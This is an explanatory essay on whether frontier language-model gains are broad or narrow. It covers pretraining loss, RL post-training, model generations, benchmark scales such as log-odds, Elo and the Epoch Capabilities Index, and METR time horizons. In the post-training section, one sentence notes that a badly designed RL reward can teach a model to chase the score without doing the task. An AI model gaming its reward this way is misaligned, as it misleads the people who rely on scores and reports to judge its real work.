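# Are AI capability gains broad or narrow? Generational leaps and post-training improvements in frontier models

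## How a language model is trained, and what counts as a new generation

A large language model is a program that reads text and estimates what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and the companies that make them (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) release stronger ones every few months. Nearly every release scores higher than the one before on benchmarks, the standard sets of questions and tasks that researchers use to compare models. Researchers disagree about what the higher scores mean. Some think a single general ability is growing and improves performance on everything at once. Others think developers produce the gains task by task, by training on the sorts of work that benchmarks contain. If the first group is right, models should also get better at work that nobody trained them for, whereas the second view implies that they should get better at such work slowly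 or not at all. Much of the argument depends on how the models are made, which involves two main stages.

### Pretraining and the base model

In pretraining, the developer splits a very large body of text and other data into tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure compares those probabilities with the token that actually followed, then adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make that token slightly more probable. It repeats this over an enormous number of tokens. Nobody specifies which skills the model should learn, so it can learn anything that helps predict text, including spelling, arithmetic and programming conventions.

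Training on next-word prediction produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may write an answer or, as if continuing a worksheet, more questions. OpenAI's GPT-3, from May 2020, showed how much such a model could still do. It had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2. The essayist Gwern described it translating, doing arithmetic, unscrambling anagrams and solving analogies from American college entrance tests after seeing examples in the prompt, without further training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, still regards next-word prediction training as the core of the technology. He writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the many other methods in modern AI are mostly ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large corpus.

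Developers judge a base model by its pretraining loss, or log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the computation: look up the probability that the model gave to each true token in a text, take the negative natural logarithm of each, and average the results. For a text of N tokens t₁ to t_N,

loss = −(1/N) × [ ln p(t₁) + ln p(t₂ | t₁) + … + ln p(t_N | t₁, …, t_N₋₁) ]

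where p(t₂ | t₁) is the probability of the second token after the model has read the first. Take the sentence "Cats chase mice", count each word as one token, and suppose that two base models give these probabilities:

| Token | Model A: p | Model A: −ln p | Model B: p | Model B: −ln p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.04 | 3.22 |
| chase | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| mice | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
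| Average (the loss) | | 2.30 | | 1.61 |

Model B has the lower loss, so it is the better predictor. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, which is 10 for Model A and 5 for Model B. A perplexity of 10 means that Model A's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens.

The text has to be held out, meaning that the model never saw it in training. Otherwise a model that had memorised the test would look like a good predictor. According to Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team said the company's private codebase was its best held-out text, because the team knew it was not on the public internet. Comparisons between companies are harder because different tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens) and different training data shift the number, as the blogger thezvi (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.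 A tokenizer that cuts the same text into fewer, longer tokens makes N smaller, so the average changes even if the model predicts the text equally well.

Loss is also an average over all the tokens in the test text, and the average alone doesn't show which tokens became easier to predict. It doesn't measure ability directly, either. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, but it could still be arbitrarily capable.

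### Post-training and reasoning models

Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model still learns to predict the next token, but from examples of questions with helpful answers. This teaches it to answer a question, where a base model might only have continued the text.

Reinforcement learning (RL) works differently, because nobody has to write out a good answer. Suppose the task is a maths problem with a known solution. The model writes sixteen attempts, and a program checks the final line of each and finds five correct. The training procedure then makes the tokens in those five attempts more probable and those in the other eleven less probable. The method suits verifiable tasks, where a program can check the answer, such as maths problems with a known result or code that has to pass tests. No program can check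 a eulogy or a negotiating strategy in this way, so developers use ratings from people or from another model, which are slower to collect or easier to fool.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), credits RL with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and be helpful, honest and harmless assistants, among other things. Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments, each a task setting with its own reward, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post. A badly designed reward in even one of them can teach a model to chase the score instead of doing the task.

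Raschka divides the work into three parts: pretraining gives the model knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and the harness (the software around the model that supplies tools and files) lets it apply the knowledge. This division is probably too simple, since RL can also take a procedure that the base model carried out only once in a hundred tries and make it reliable. Whether that counts as access or new ability is partly a matter of definition. As Kaplan points out, though, pretraining loss describes the raw base model and does not depend on RL, so two products built on the same base have the same pretraining loss even if they perform differently.

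In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, which Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, counts as the first reasoning models. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of steps before it answers, and RL has made useful chains more likely. These models use more computation per answer because every token they write takes one pass through the network. An answer of 5,000 tokens takes at least a hundred times the computation of an answer of 50.

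The extra passes help because a single pass can do only a limited amount of computation. Multiplying two eight-digit numbers is too much for one pass, but if the model writes down the partial products, later passes can read them and add them up. A long chain also lets the model notice a mistake and go back. Users and testers can often set how much effort a model uses, so one model can have several scores on the same test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of the company's 2026 flagship model, reports the highest score across effort settings.

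Developers also had a financial reason to take this approach. Reasoning training let companies use computation to improve models they had already pretrained at great expense. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported that, for a time, this brought comparable gains at a tiny fraction of the cost.

### How large, how broad, and from which stage

Arguments about a new model often don't distinguish between how much better it is, how many kinds of task it is better at, and which stage of training made the difference, though these can vary independently.

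AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, was a very large but very narrow gain. It was superhuman at Go, but, as Greg Burnham writes in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, it was nonsense to ask it to do anything else. Five of the results in OpenAI's comparison of GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, form a small but broad pattern. The newer model gained between 0.4 and 2.9 points on tests of web research, life science, software engineering, medicine and design. Any one of those differences could be noise, but five gains in fields with little in common look more like a slight general improvement. The release also brought some very big jumps.

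One of those jumps shows why it is hard to judge breadth from a single score. On a test of reading printed string-quartet music, the score OpenAI reported rose from 0.19 to 0.84, where 1 is a perfect transcription. Training on sheet music alone could explain that gain. But Astra also improved considerably at locating small items on a computer screen, so better general vision might explain both improvements. Only results on other visual tasks, preferably ones OpenAI did not train for, could distinguish between these explanations.

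The size of a gain is also a poor guide to its practical effect. The programmer Willison (2026) wrote that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, both from late 2025, were only incrementally better than earlier models but had crossed an invisible line, after which they could solve many much harder coding problems.

Pretraining loss can help show which stage of training produced a gain. GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but very different capability scores, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the difference to RL. Similarly, Ivanov found that among 19 reasoning models with openly published parameters, later models scored higher at a given base-model loss. Neither result measures how broad the gains were. The claim that pretraining produces broad gains and RL produces narrow ones is in dispute and needs separate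 evidence.

### Generations and version numbers

In the strict sense, a generation is a set of models built on a newly pretrained base, but companies use the word more loosely. For example, OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra "a new generation of intelligence" and credited pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment work.

Version numbers are an unreliable guide to generations. Epoch AI believes that OpenAI made GPT-5 by scaling up post-training on a smaller model than GPT-4.5. There is no GPT-5.3 Thinking, so OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) compares GPT-5.4 Thinking with GPT-5.2 Thinking. Other parts of a name mark price tiers. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna are faster and cheaper companions to Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* says they were trained with similar methods, which doesn't establish how their base models are related. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic post-trained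 Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 in the same batch, and that Fable 5.2 had the larger and stronger base despite its lower number.

Companies seldom announce which base model a product uses, so outsiders infer it. Two products with equal loss may share a base model, but this isn't proof, since separate pretraining runs can end at the same loss. A later knowledge cutoff is a weaker clue to a new base model, because a developer can also train an old one on recent data. GPT-6 Astra's knowledge, for example, runs to April 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*. 机器之心's *刚刚，OpenAI最大预训练模型Doug曝光* (2026) reports the research firm SemiAnalysis's view that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all rest on base models from the GPT-4o era, though OpenAI has never confirmed this.

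The evidence is better for the most recent change, because OpenAI published the losses of 13 base models in November 2026. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) find in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the losses fell slowly from 2022, then much faster after a break in the trend in February 2026. The chronology below combines these clues.

| Date | Model | Base model | Post-training |
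|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | New | None at release |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | New | Fine-tuning and RL from human ratings |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | New, with a new tokenizer | Broadly the same kind as GPT-4's |
| September to December 2024 | o1-preview, o1 | Probably GPT-4o's | New: large-scale RL for reasoning |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | New and larger | No reasoning training |
| April 2025 | o3 | Probably GPT-4o's or a close relative | New: more RL for reasoning |
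| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Smaller than GPT-4.5's; from the GPT-4o era, according to SemiAnalysis | New: a fast model, a reasoning model and a router that chooses between them |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 | Improving again from GPT-5.3 on, by thezvi's reading | New, including a reasoning model in GPT-5.4 Thinking |
| 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI credits advances in pretraining | OpenAI also credits RL and alignment training |
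| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Much lower loss than GPT-5.2's; unclear whether new since GPT-6 | Details unknown |

A new base model may not be much better than the previous one. thezvi sees little difference in OpenAI's pretraining over the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, and concludes that the company's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, released between June 2024 and February 2025, have the same published loss, while the Claude models of 2026 have lower losses.

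### A deep world and a contingent one

Burnham argues that improvement on twenty benchmarks at once does not show that a new model has become more capable in general, because a quite different kind of change would produce the same scores.

In the world Burnham calls "deep", a single underlying ability governs how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated. The only thing developers can improve is that ability, and doing so makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and improving each one takes completely different work. Scores still climb together because developers do all of that work at the same time, to meet customers' demand for models that can do many things.

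In the deep world, a model trained for a year only on mathematics would also get better at drafting contracts, whereas in the contingent world its contracts would be no better or worse than before. But commercial developers tend to train on both mathematics and contracts. Both scores then rise in either world, so benchmark results can't be used to distinguish the two.

The field's history has examples of both. AlphaGo looked like a product of the contingent world. A few years later, models trained only to predict web text were beating specialised programs at one language task after another, as one would expect in the deep world. Burnham leans slightly toward the contingent reading of the present but also expects some generalisation across tasks, and the two worlds are best read as the ends of a scale. Different stages of training might fall at different points on that scale, if pretraining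 improved many abilities together while RL mainly improved those it rewarded.

In the deep world, a better model also improves at work outside its training data, without extra spending. In a purely contingent world, Burnham writes, every percentage point on every benchmark "must be paid for", and models keep improving across the board only while developers have the money and data to continue.

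## Measuring the size of a jump between two models

Burnham measures progress in percentage points, but the value of a point depends on the starting score. Suppose a model scores 50% on one test and its successor scores 60%, while on a second test they score 85% and 95%. Both gains are ten points, but the number of wrong answers falls by a fifth on the first test and by two thirds on the second.

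### Points, errors and odds

The share of errors removed is the fall in the error rate divided by the old error rate, so it accounts for how much room the model had to improve. It is (50 − 40)/50 = 20% on the first test and (15 − 5)/15 = 67% on the second. This is the natural measure for a company that pays someone to find and repair every mistake. It works badly on very hard tests, where a model that goes from 1% to 5% correct solves five times as many problems but removes only 4% of its errors.

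Log-odds treat scores near 0% and scores near 100% alike. The odds of a right answer are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong, p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. A score of 50% has odds of 1 and log-odds of 0, while 60% has odds of 1.5 and log-odds of 0.41. When a score rises from 85% to 95%, the odds go from 5.7 to 19 and the log-odds from 1.73 to 2.94, a gain of 1.21.

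| Rise in score | Percentage points | Share of errors removed | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | 10 | 20% | 0.41 |
| 85% to 95% | 10 | 67% | 1.21 |
| 1% to 5% | 4 | 4% | 1.65 |
| 13.4% to 44.7% | 31.3 | 36% | 1.65 |

The last row uses real scores from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions in subjects from chemistry to law. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the best model scored 13.4% when the test came out in early 2025, and Google's Gemini 3.1 later reached 44.7%. That rise is much larger in points than one from 1% to 5%, but the two are equal in log-odds. Points measure how many more of these particular questions the model gets right, while log-odds are closer to a guess at how much better it had to become, assuming that the first and last few per cent of a test are the hardest to gain.

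All three measures mislead when a test's real limits are not 0% and 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that random guessing scores 25% on a four-option test, and that mistakes in a benchmark can keep even a perfect model below 100%. If 6% of the answer key is wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 94%. A rise from 88% to 92% then removes two thirds of the errors that any model could remove, rather than the one third calculated from the raw scores.

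Since 2024, frontier models have all scored between 88% and 93% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects. The range is so narrow that the differences may be noise, but in log-odds 88% and 93% are 0.59 apart, which is more than the gap between 50% and 60%. Researchers call a test saturated when scores bunch together like this. They replace it with a harder one, and then the old and new models no longer have a test in common.

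### Head-to-head wins

Some work has no answer key. To compare the web pages that two models build, arena sites show a person both results without naming the models and ask which is better. The sites turn these votes into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one side wins:

P(new model wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

An Elo gap of 100 points means the new model wins 64% of the time, and a gap of 400 means it wins 91%. A 60% win rate corresponds to a gap of 70 points. The gap is also a log-odds measure, but it uses the odds of winning a comparison instead of the odds of answering correctly, and it multiplies the log-odds by about 174.

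Elo ratings have no upper limit, but they don't reflect how much better the winning answer was. If a new model's answers are always slightly better and the judges notice, it wins every comparison and the gap grows without limit. Both models handle easy requests well, so people choose almost at random and a real improvement barely widens the gap. The gap also depends on the judges' taste in tone and layout. It is therefore a fair measure of how often people prefer the new model on the requests they happen to bring, but a poor measure of how much more the model can do.

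### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts models on one scale even if they never took the same test. Ho and colleagues, who work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, set out the method. As models improve, their scores on a benchmark tend to follow an S-curve: close to zero while the test is too hard, then a steady climb, then a plateau. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

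score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here C is the model's capability, and D and α are the benchmark's difficulty and slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope is steep when the benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard, because a small improvement in capability then lets a model solve many more of them.

The function σ turns log-odds into a probability, so taking the log-odds of both sides undoes it:

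ln(score/(1 − score)) = α(C − D)

Write this equation for an old and a new model on the same benchmark, and subtract one from the other. The difficulty cancels:

gain in log-odds = α(C_new − C_old)

A gain in capability equals the gain in log-odds divided by the benchmark's slope. A rise in score from 50% to 60% is a gain of 0.41 units of capability on a benchmark with a slope of 1, and half that on one with a slope of 2.

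The same arithmetic can compare two models that took different tests, if a third model took both. Suppose an old model scored 60% on an easy test, a new model scored 50% on a hard test, and a middle model, released between them, scored 90% on the easy test and 20% on the hard one. If both tests have a slope of 1 and the easy test has a difficulty of zero, the old model's capability is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 and the middle model's is ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. The middle model scored 20% on the hard test, so that test's difficulty is 1.39 above the model's capability, at 3.58. The new model scored 50% on the hard test, so its capability equals the test's difficulty, 3.58.

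| | Easy test (D = 0) | Hard test (D = 3.58) | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 60% | not taken; formula predicts 4% | 0.41 |
| Middle model | 90% | 20% | 2.20 |
| New model | not taken; formula predicts 97% | 50% | 3.58 |

One shared model is enough in the example only because the slopes are assumed. Estimating the slopes too requires at least two models that took both tests. If the two models' scores differ by 1 in log-odds on the easy test and by 2 on the hard test, the hard test has twice the slope.

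Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They then used a computer to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. Many sets of values fit equally well, because adding ten to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving every slope. To fix the scale, they set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch's public version stretches and shifts the numbers so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 130 and GPT-5 is 150.

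A score of 150 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with other scores. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results before it scores a model, and it leaves out Elo-style tests because the formula needs scores between 0 and 1. It refits everything whenever new results arrive, so a model's score can shift slightly even if nobody has retested it. The scale is least certain for the newest benchmarks. Ho and colleagues think the method overestimates their difficulty because few models do well on them.

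A more serious weakness is that the index overestimates models whose developers train specifically for the benchmarks. Epoch sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) do this more aggressively than others. Separately, the formula describes each model's capability with a single number, which may not be enough.

### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit research group that evaluates AI systems, measures capability in a more familiar unit, human working time. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

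METR first pays skilled people to do each task and records how long they take. It combines the successful attempts with a geometric mean, so times of 30, 60 and 120 minutes give 60. An AI agent then attempts the same task, usually six times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. For each model METR fits a curve to the results:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

where p is the probability of success, t is the human time, and a and b are numbers estimated for that model. The horizon is the value of t at which p is 50%. At that point the left side is zero, so log₂(t) = a/b. Take a model with a horizon of one hour and b = 0.6, which means that each doubling of task length costs it 0.6 in log-odds. The curve gives it a 65% chance on a half-hour task and 35% on a two-hour task.

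A two-hour horizon describes how long tasks take people, and the AI usually finishes much sooner. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so the AI doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Almost all the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the people METR timed were as new to the project as a new hire would be.

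METR also publishes an 80% horizon, but it is not separate evidence from the 50% horizon, because both come from the same two-parameter curve. METR (2026) warns that a model that improves on the longest tasks can end up with a shorter 80% horizon, because the improvement flattens the curve.

Time horizons and the capability scale agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues found that capability predicted the logarithm of the time horizon with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be perfect). When Epoch launched the ECI, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon. The two measures are not fully independent, because both depend heavily on tasks that a program can grade. Pretraining loss avoids that problem but can't measure the distance between two finished products.

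### Was GPT-5 a smaller step than GPT-4?

Many users and commentators found GPT-5 disappointing when it came out, because they remembered GPT-4 as a much bigger advance over GPT-3. Epoch AI tried to check this by comparing the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4 with the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5. It could not use the same benchmarks for both, because most tests on which GPT-3 had scored above a trivial level had saturated before GPT-5 appeared. Later OpenAI models had reached 93% on MMLU and 99% on HumanEval, a programming test. Epoch instead chose widely cited tests from each period on which the earlier model had struggled. It compared the rises in percentage points and found dramatic gains both times.

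That evidence is weaker than it looks. A benchmark that the old model did poorly on and that later became famous is likely to show a large rise, whatever the true size of the advance. Epoch calls its approach naive and concedes that going from 90% to 95% is arguably harder than going from 50% to 55%. For some tests it also had to use later versions of GPT-4, including one from April 2024, so it probably understated the second gain.

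Time horizons allow a more direct comparison. GPT-4's horizon was 36 times GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times GPT-4's. The first gain took 34 months and the second 29, so the horizon doubled every 6.6 months in the first period and every 6.2 months in the second.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a later suite of 228 tasks, up from 170. On the new suite, GPT-4's estimate fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. METR did not run GPT-3 again. If GPT-3 keeps its old figure of about nine seconds, the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is now proportionally larger than the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, whereas on the old suite it was smaller.

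| | GPT-3 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Time between releases | 34 months | 29 months |
| Growth in horizon, original tasks | 36 times | 25 times |
| Time per doubling, original tasks | 6.6 months | 6.2 months |
| Growth in horizon, new tasks (old figure for GPT-3) | 23 times | 61 times |
| Time per doubling, new tasks | 7.5 months | 4.9 months |

The intervals around these estimates are wide, at 1.6 to 6.9 minutes for GPT-4 on the new tasks and 117 to 480 minutes for GPT-5. The estimates are therefore too uncertain to conclude that the second jump was larger, but neither set of tasks supports the common impression that it was far smaller.

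### Why frequent releases make progress look slow

GPT-5 probably seemed like a small improvement because people compared it with the models they had been using the week before. GPT-4 topped the ECI for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, Epoch AI found. By the time GPT-5 arrived, OpenAI had already delivered most of the improvement over GPT-4 in other models. On the scale that Ho and colleagues use, GPT-4 is at 1.60, GPT-4o at 1.77, o1 at 2.28, o3 at 2.51 and GPT-5 at 2.65. Someone who moved straight from GPT-4 to GPT-5 gained 1.05 units, while someone who moved from o3 gained 0.14, about an eighth as much.

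OpenAI's next releases followed the same pattern, with even shorter gaps.

| Model | Release | ECI | Confidence interval | Gain on the row above | Days since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 147.3 to 156.3 | | |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 149.8 | 147.2 to 156.2 | −0.2 | 98 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 153.8 | 151.2 to 160.3 | 3.9 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 156.2 | 153.7 to 163.8 | 2.5 | 84 |
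| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 158.6 | 156.4 to 165.9 | 2.4 | 49 |

Each step is small compared with its uncertainty, and the first is slightly negative. But over the whole period of less than nine months, the index rose by 8.6 points, and the intervals for GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 do not overlap. Lee reports for Epoch AI in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that later in 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol scored 162 and GPT-6 Astra scored 166.

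A yearly rate is a fairer measure than the gap between neighbouring releases, because a company can spread the same progress over two releases or ten. Ho and colleagues fitted a line through every model that set a new record, and estimate that the best available models improved by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). A rate calculated from only two models depends a good deal on which two are chosen. The rate from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is only 0.44 units a year, partly because GPT-4 was far ahead of other models when it was released.

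### No scale has natural units

A yearly rate still needs a unit, and *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Lewis, 2026) argues that AI capability has none. Calling one model a big leap and another a small increment requires a scale on which each unit is the same amount of improvement, just as each degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature. Lewis writes that benchmark scores, time horizons and the ECI all measure something related to capability but may give a distorted picture of it.

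The mathematics of the ECI confirms this. Replacing every capability C with e^C, and rewriting the formula to match, leaves the predicted scores exactly the same. On the original scale the best models improve by a steady 0.55 units a year, but on the new one they improve by 73% a year, so each year's step is bigger than the last. No benchmark result can favour one scale over the other. Epoch describes the ECI as linear, meaning that a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on it, but this linearity follows from the choice of S-curve.

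Any such change of scale preserves the order of the models. It also preserves which of two jumps is larger when one contains the other. For example, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 both lie between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, so the jump from GPT-5 to Astra is larger than the jump from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 on every scale that keeps the models in that order.

Comparing the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 with the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is harder, because the second begins where the first ends. Stretching the scale above or below GPT-4 can make either jump the larger one. The most anyone can do is name the scale and check whether other reasonable scales give the same result. So "GPT-5 was a smaller advance" can't be simply true or false, unlike a claim such as "GPT-5 could do programming tasks dozens of times longer than GPT-4 could."

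### Are equal multiples equally hard?

Lewis's objection may apply to time horizons too. Although a minute is a natural unit, a minute of human work need not be equally hard for an AI at every length of task. METR fits its curve by assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models.

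Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, replaced METR's straight line with a curve that can rise more steeply in some places than in others, and let the data determine its shape. They fitted the curve on four fifths of the task families, predicted the results on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every family had served as the test. Their predictions were more accurate than the straight line's on all twelve measures they used.

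The curve rises fairly steadily, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. AIs were hardly more likely to fail a task that takes a person half an hour than one that takes a few minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold rises and look identical on METR's chart. The correction matters most for six models whose horizons METR had estimated at between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the new curve and the old line are nearly the same.

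Nguyen and Fithian's method also gives each AI an abstract ability score, much like the C in Epoch's formula. When they rescaled those scores to fit METR's chart, the two matched almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996. METR's figures therefore space the models much as an ability score would, and are reasonably sound for comparing the abilities of GPT-4 and GPT-5, but converting those abilities into minutes is doubtful for models of GPT-4's era. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, but they see no reason to expect tasks longer than those in the current suite to follow the same trend.

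The human times are uncertain as well. METR had no valid timings for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for such errors. Counting people's failed attempts lengthened the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that lengthens all the horizons by the same proportion does not change their ratios. An error that grows with task length would change the ratios, so the trend could be wrong if, for instance, METR's fastest engineers tended to take the hardest tasks. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

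*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) shows that four different growth curves fit METR's data about equally well but diverge sharply when extended into the future. Even a robust past trend therefore doesn't settle how capabilities will grow.

Horizons also do not translate directly into everyday work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons inferred from ECI scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam discusses the objection that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible for anyone, and inferring a time horizon from the ECI is indirect. Still, a factor of 33 is hard to attribute to these problems alone, and it is evidence against using a horizon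 to decide which jobs a model can take over. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that one model is far ahead of another on the same well-specified tasks.

### When models outrun the tasks

By early 2026 the best models could do most of the tasks in METR's suite. The suite contained 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour estimate literally.

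The interval is so lopsided because the model fails few of the tasks. METR needs failures to estimate the task length at which a model fails half the time. When there are few, many different curves fit almost equally well, and some cross 50% at very long times. A model that solved every task would have no measurable horizon. Small decisions by the analysts also matter more. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting that March, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while earlier ones changed less. By May, METR had added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

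The lower end of the interval, 5.3 hours, is still useful because it equals METR's best estimate for Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released less than three months earlier. The two models' intervals overlap, but this probably overstates the doubt about which model is better, because much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks and both models attempted the same ones. A saturated suite can therefore still show that a new model is better, even when it can no longer show by how much.

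*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), which METR published on 20 November 2026, measures public models on work relevant to AI research. It concludes that these capabilities are getting harder to measure even as they grow. The new task suite includes more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old suite. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra now complete tasks that take people about one working week, and that the length of task models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

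Epoch's index gives a similar but rougher estimate. Astra scores 16 points above GPT-5, which is about 3.2 doublings of the time horizon at five points per doubling. Starting from GPT-5's 214 minutes, that gives about 33 hours. The conversion rate comes from much weaker models, so the two estimates may be close partly by luck, but both imply that a new generation of tasks was necessary.

Longer tasks do not solve the problem for work that no program can mark. In one of the new tests, models had to design evaluations for AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). In another, the models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Kinniment and colleagues model METR's own capability index, the MCI, alongside the time horizon. An index like Epoch's needs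 no human timings, so it can include tasks that nobody has been timed completing. But it needs tasks on which some models do better than others, which rules out a test that every model fails.

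## The view that one general ability is rising

A single capability scale makes most sense if models have a single capability, and Pachocki has offered a reason to think they do. He argues that most of the techniques in modern AI only harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor (or equivalently, he adds, a compressor), even though from afar they might look like the diverse techniques of older software, each targeting a specific capability. If he is right, a model's skills at law and programming have the same source, and improving that source should improve both.

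Pachocki writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that AI is "grown more than designed", because it results mainly from repeating one simple optimisation step many times on an enormous amount of computing power. OpenAI became convinced of this around 2017, after several of its research projects had kept improving with scale. It then sought far more computing power than it had planned and concentrated on a few methods that could use it. Engineers still choose the data and the design of the network, but on this account they don't build separate components for chemistry and French.

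### Why a predictor is also a compressor

Lossless compression stores a text in fewer bits (zeros and ones) and allows it to be recovered exactly. A good predictor makes this possible by giving short codes to likely text and long codes to unlikely text. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) explains the link between prediction and compression through surprisal, the smallest number of bits that can store a token for a reader who has the same model. A token with probability p has a surprisal of −log₂ p.

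In the earlier example, "Cats chase mice", Model A gave the three words probabilities of 0.02, 0.10 and 0.50. These multiply to 0.001 for the whole sentence, a surprisal of log₂(1,000), or about 10 bits. Model B gave the sentence a probability of 0.008, a surprisal of about 7 bits. An ordinary text file uses eight bits per character, or 120 bits for the sentence.

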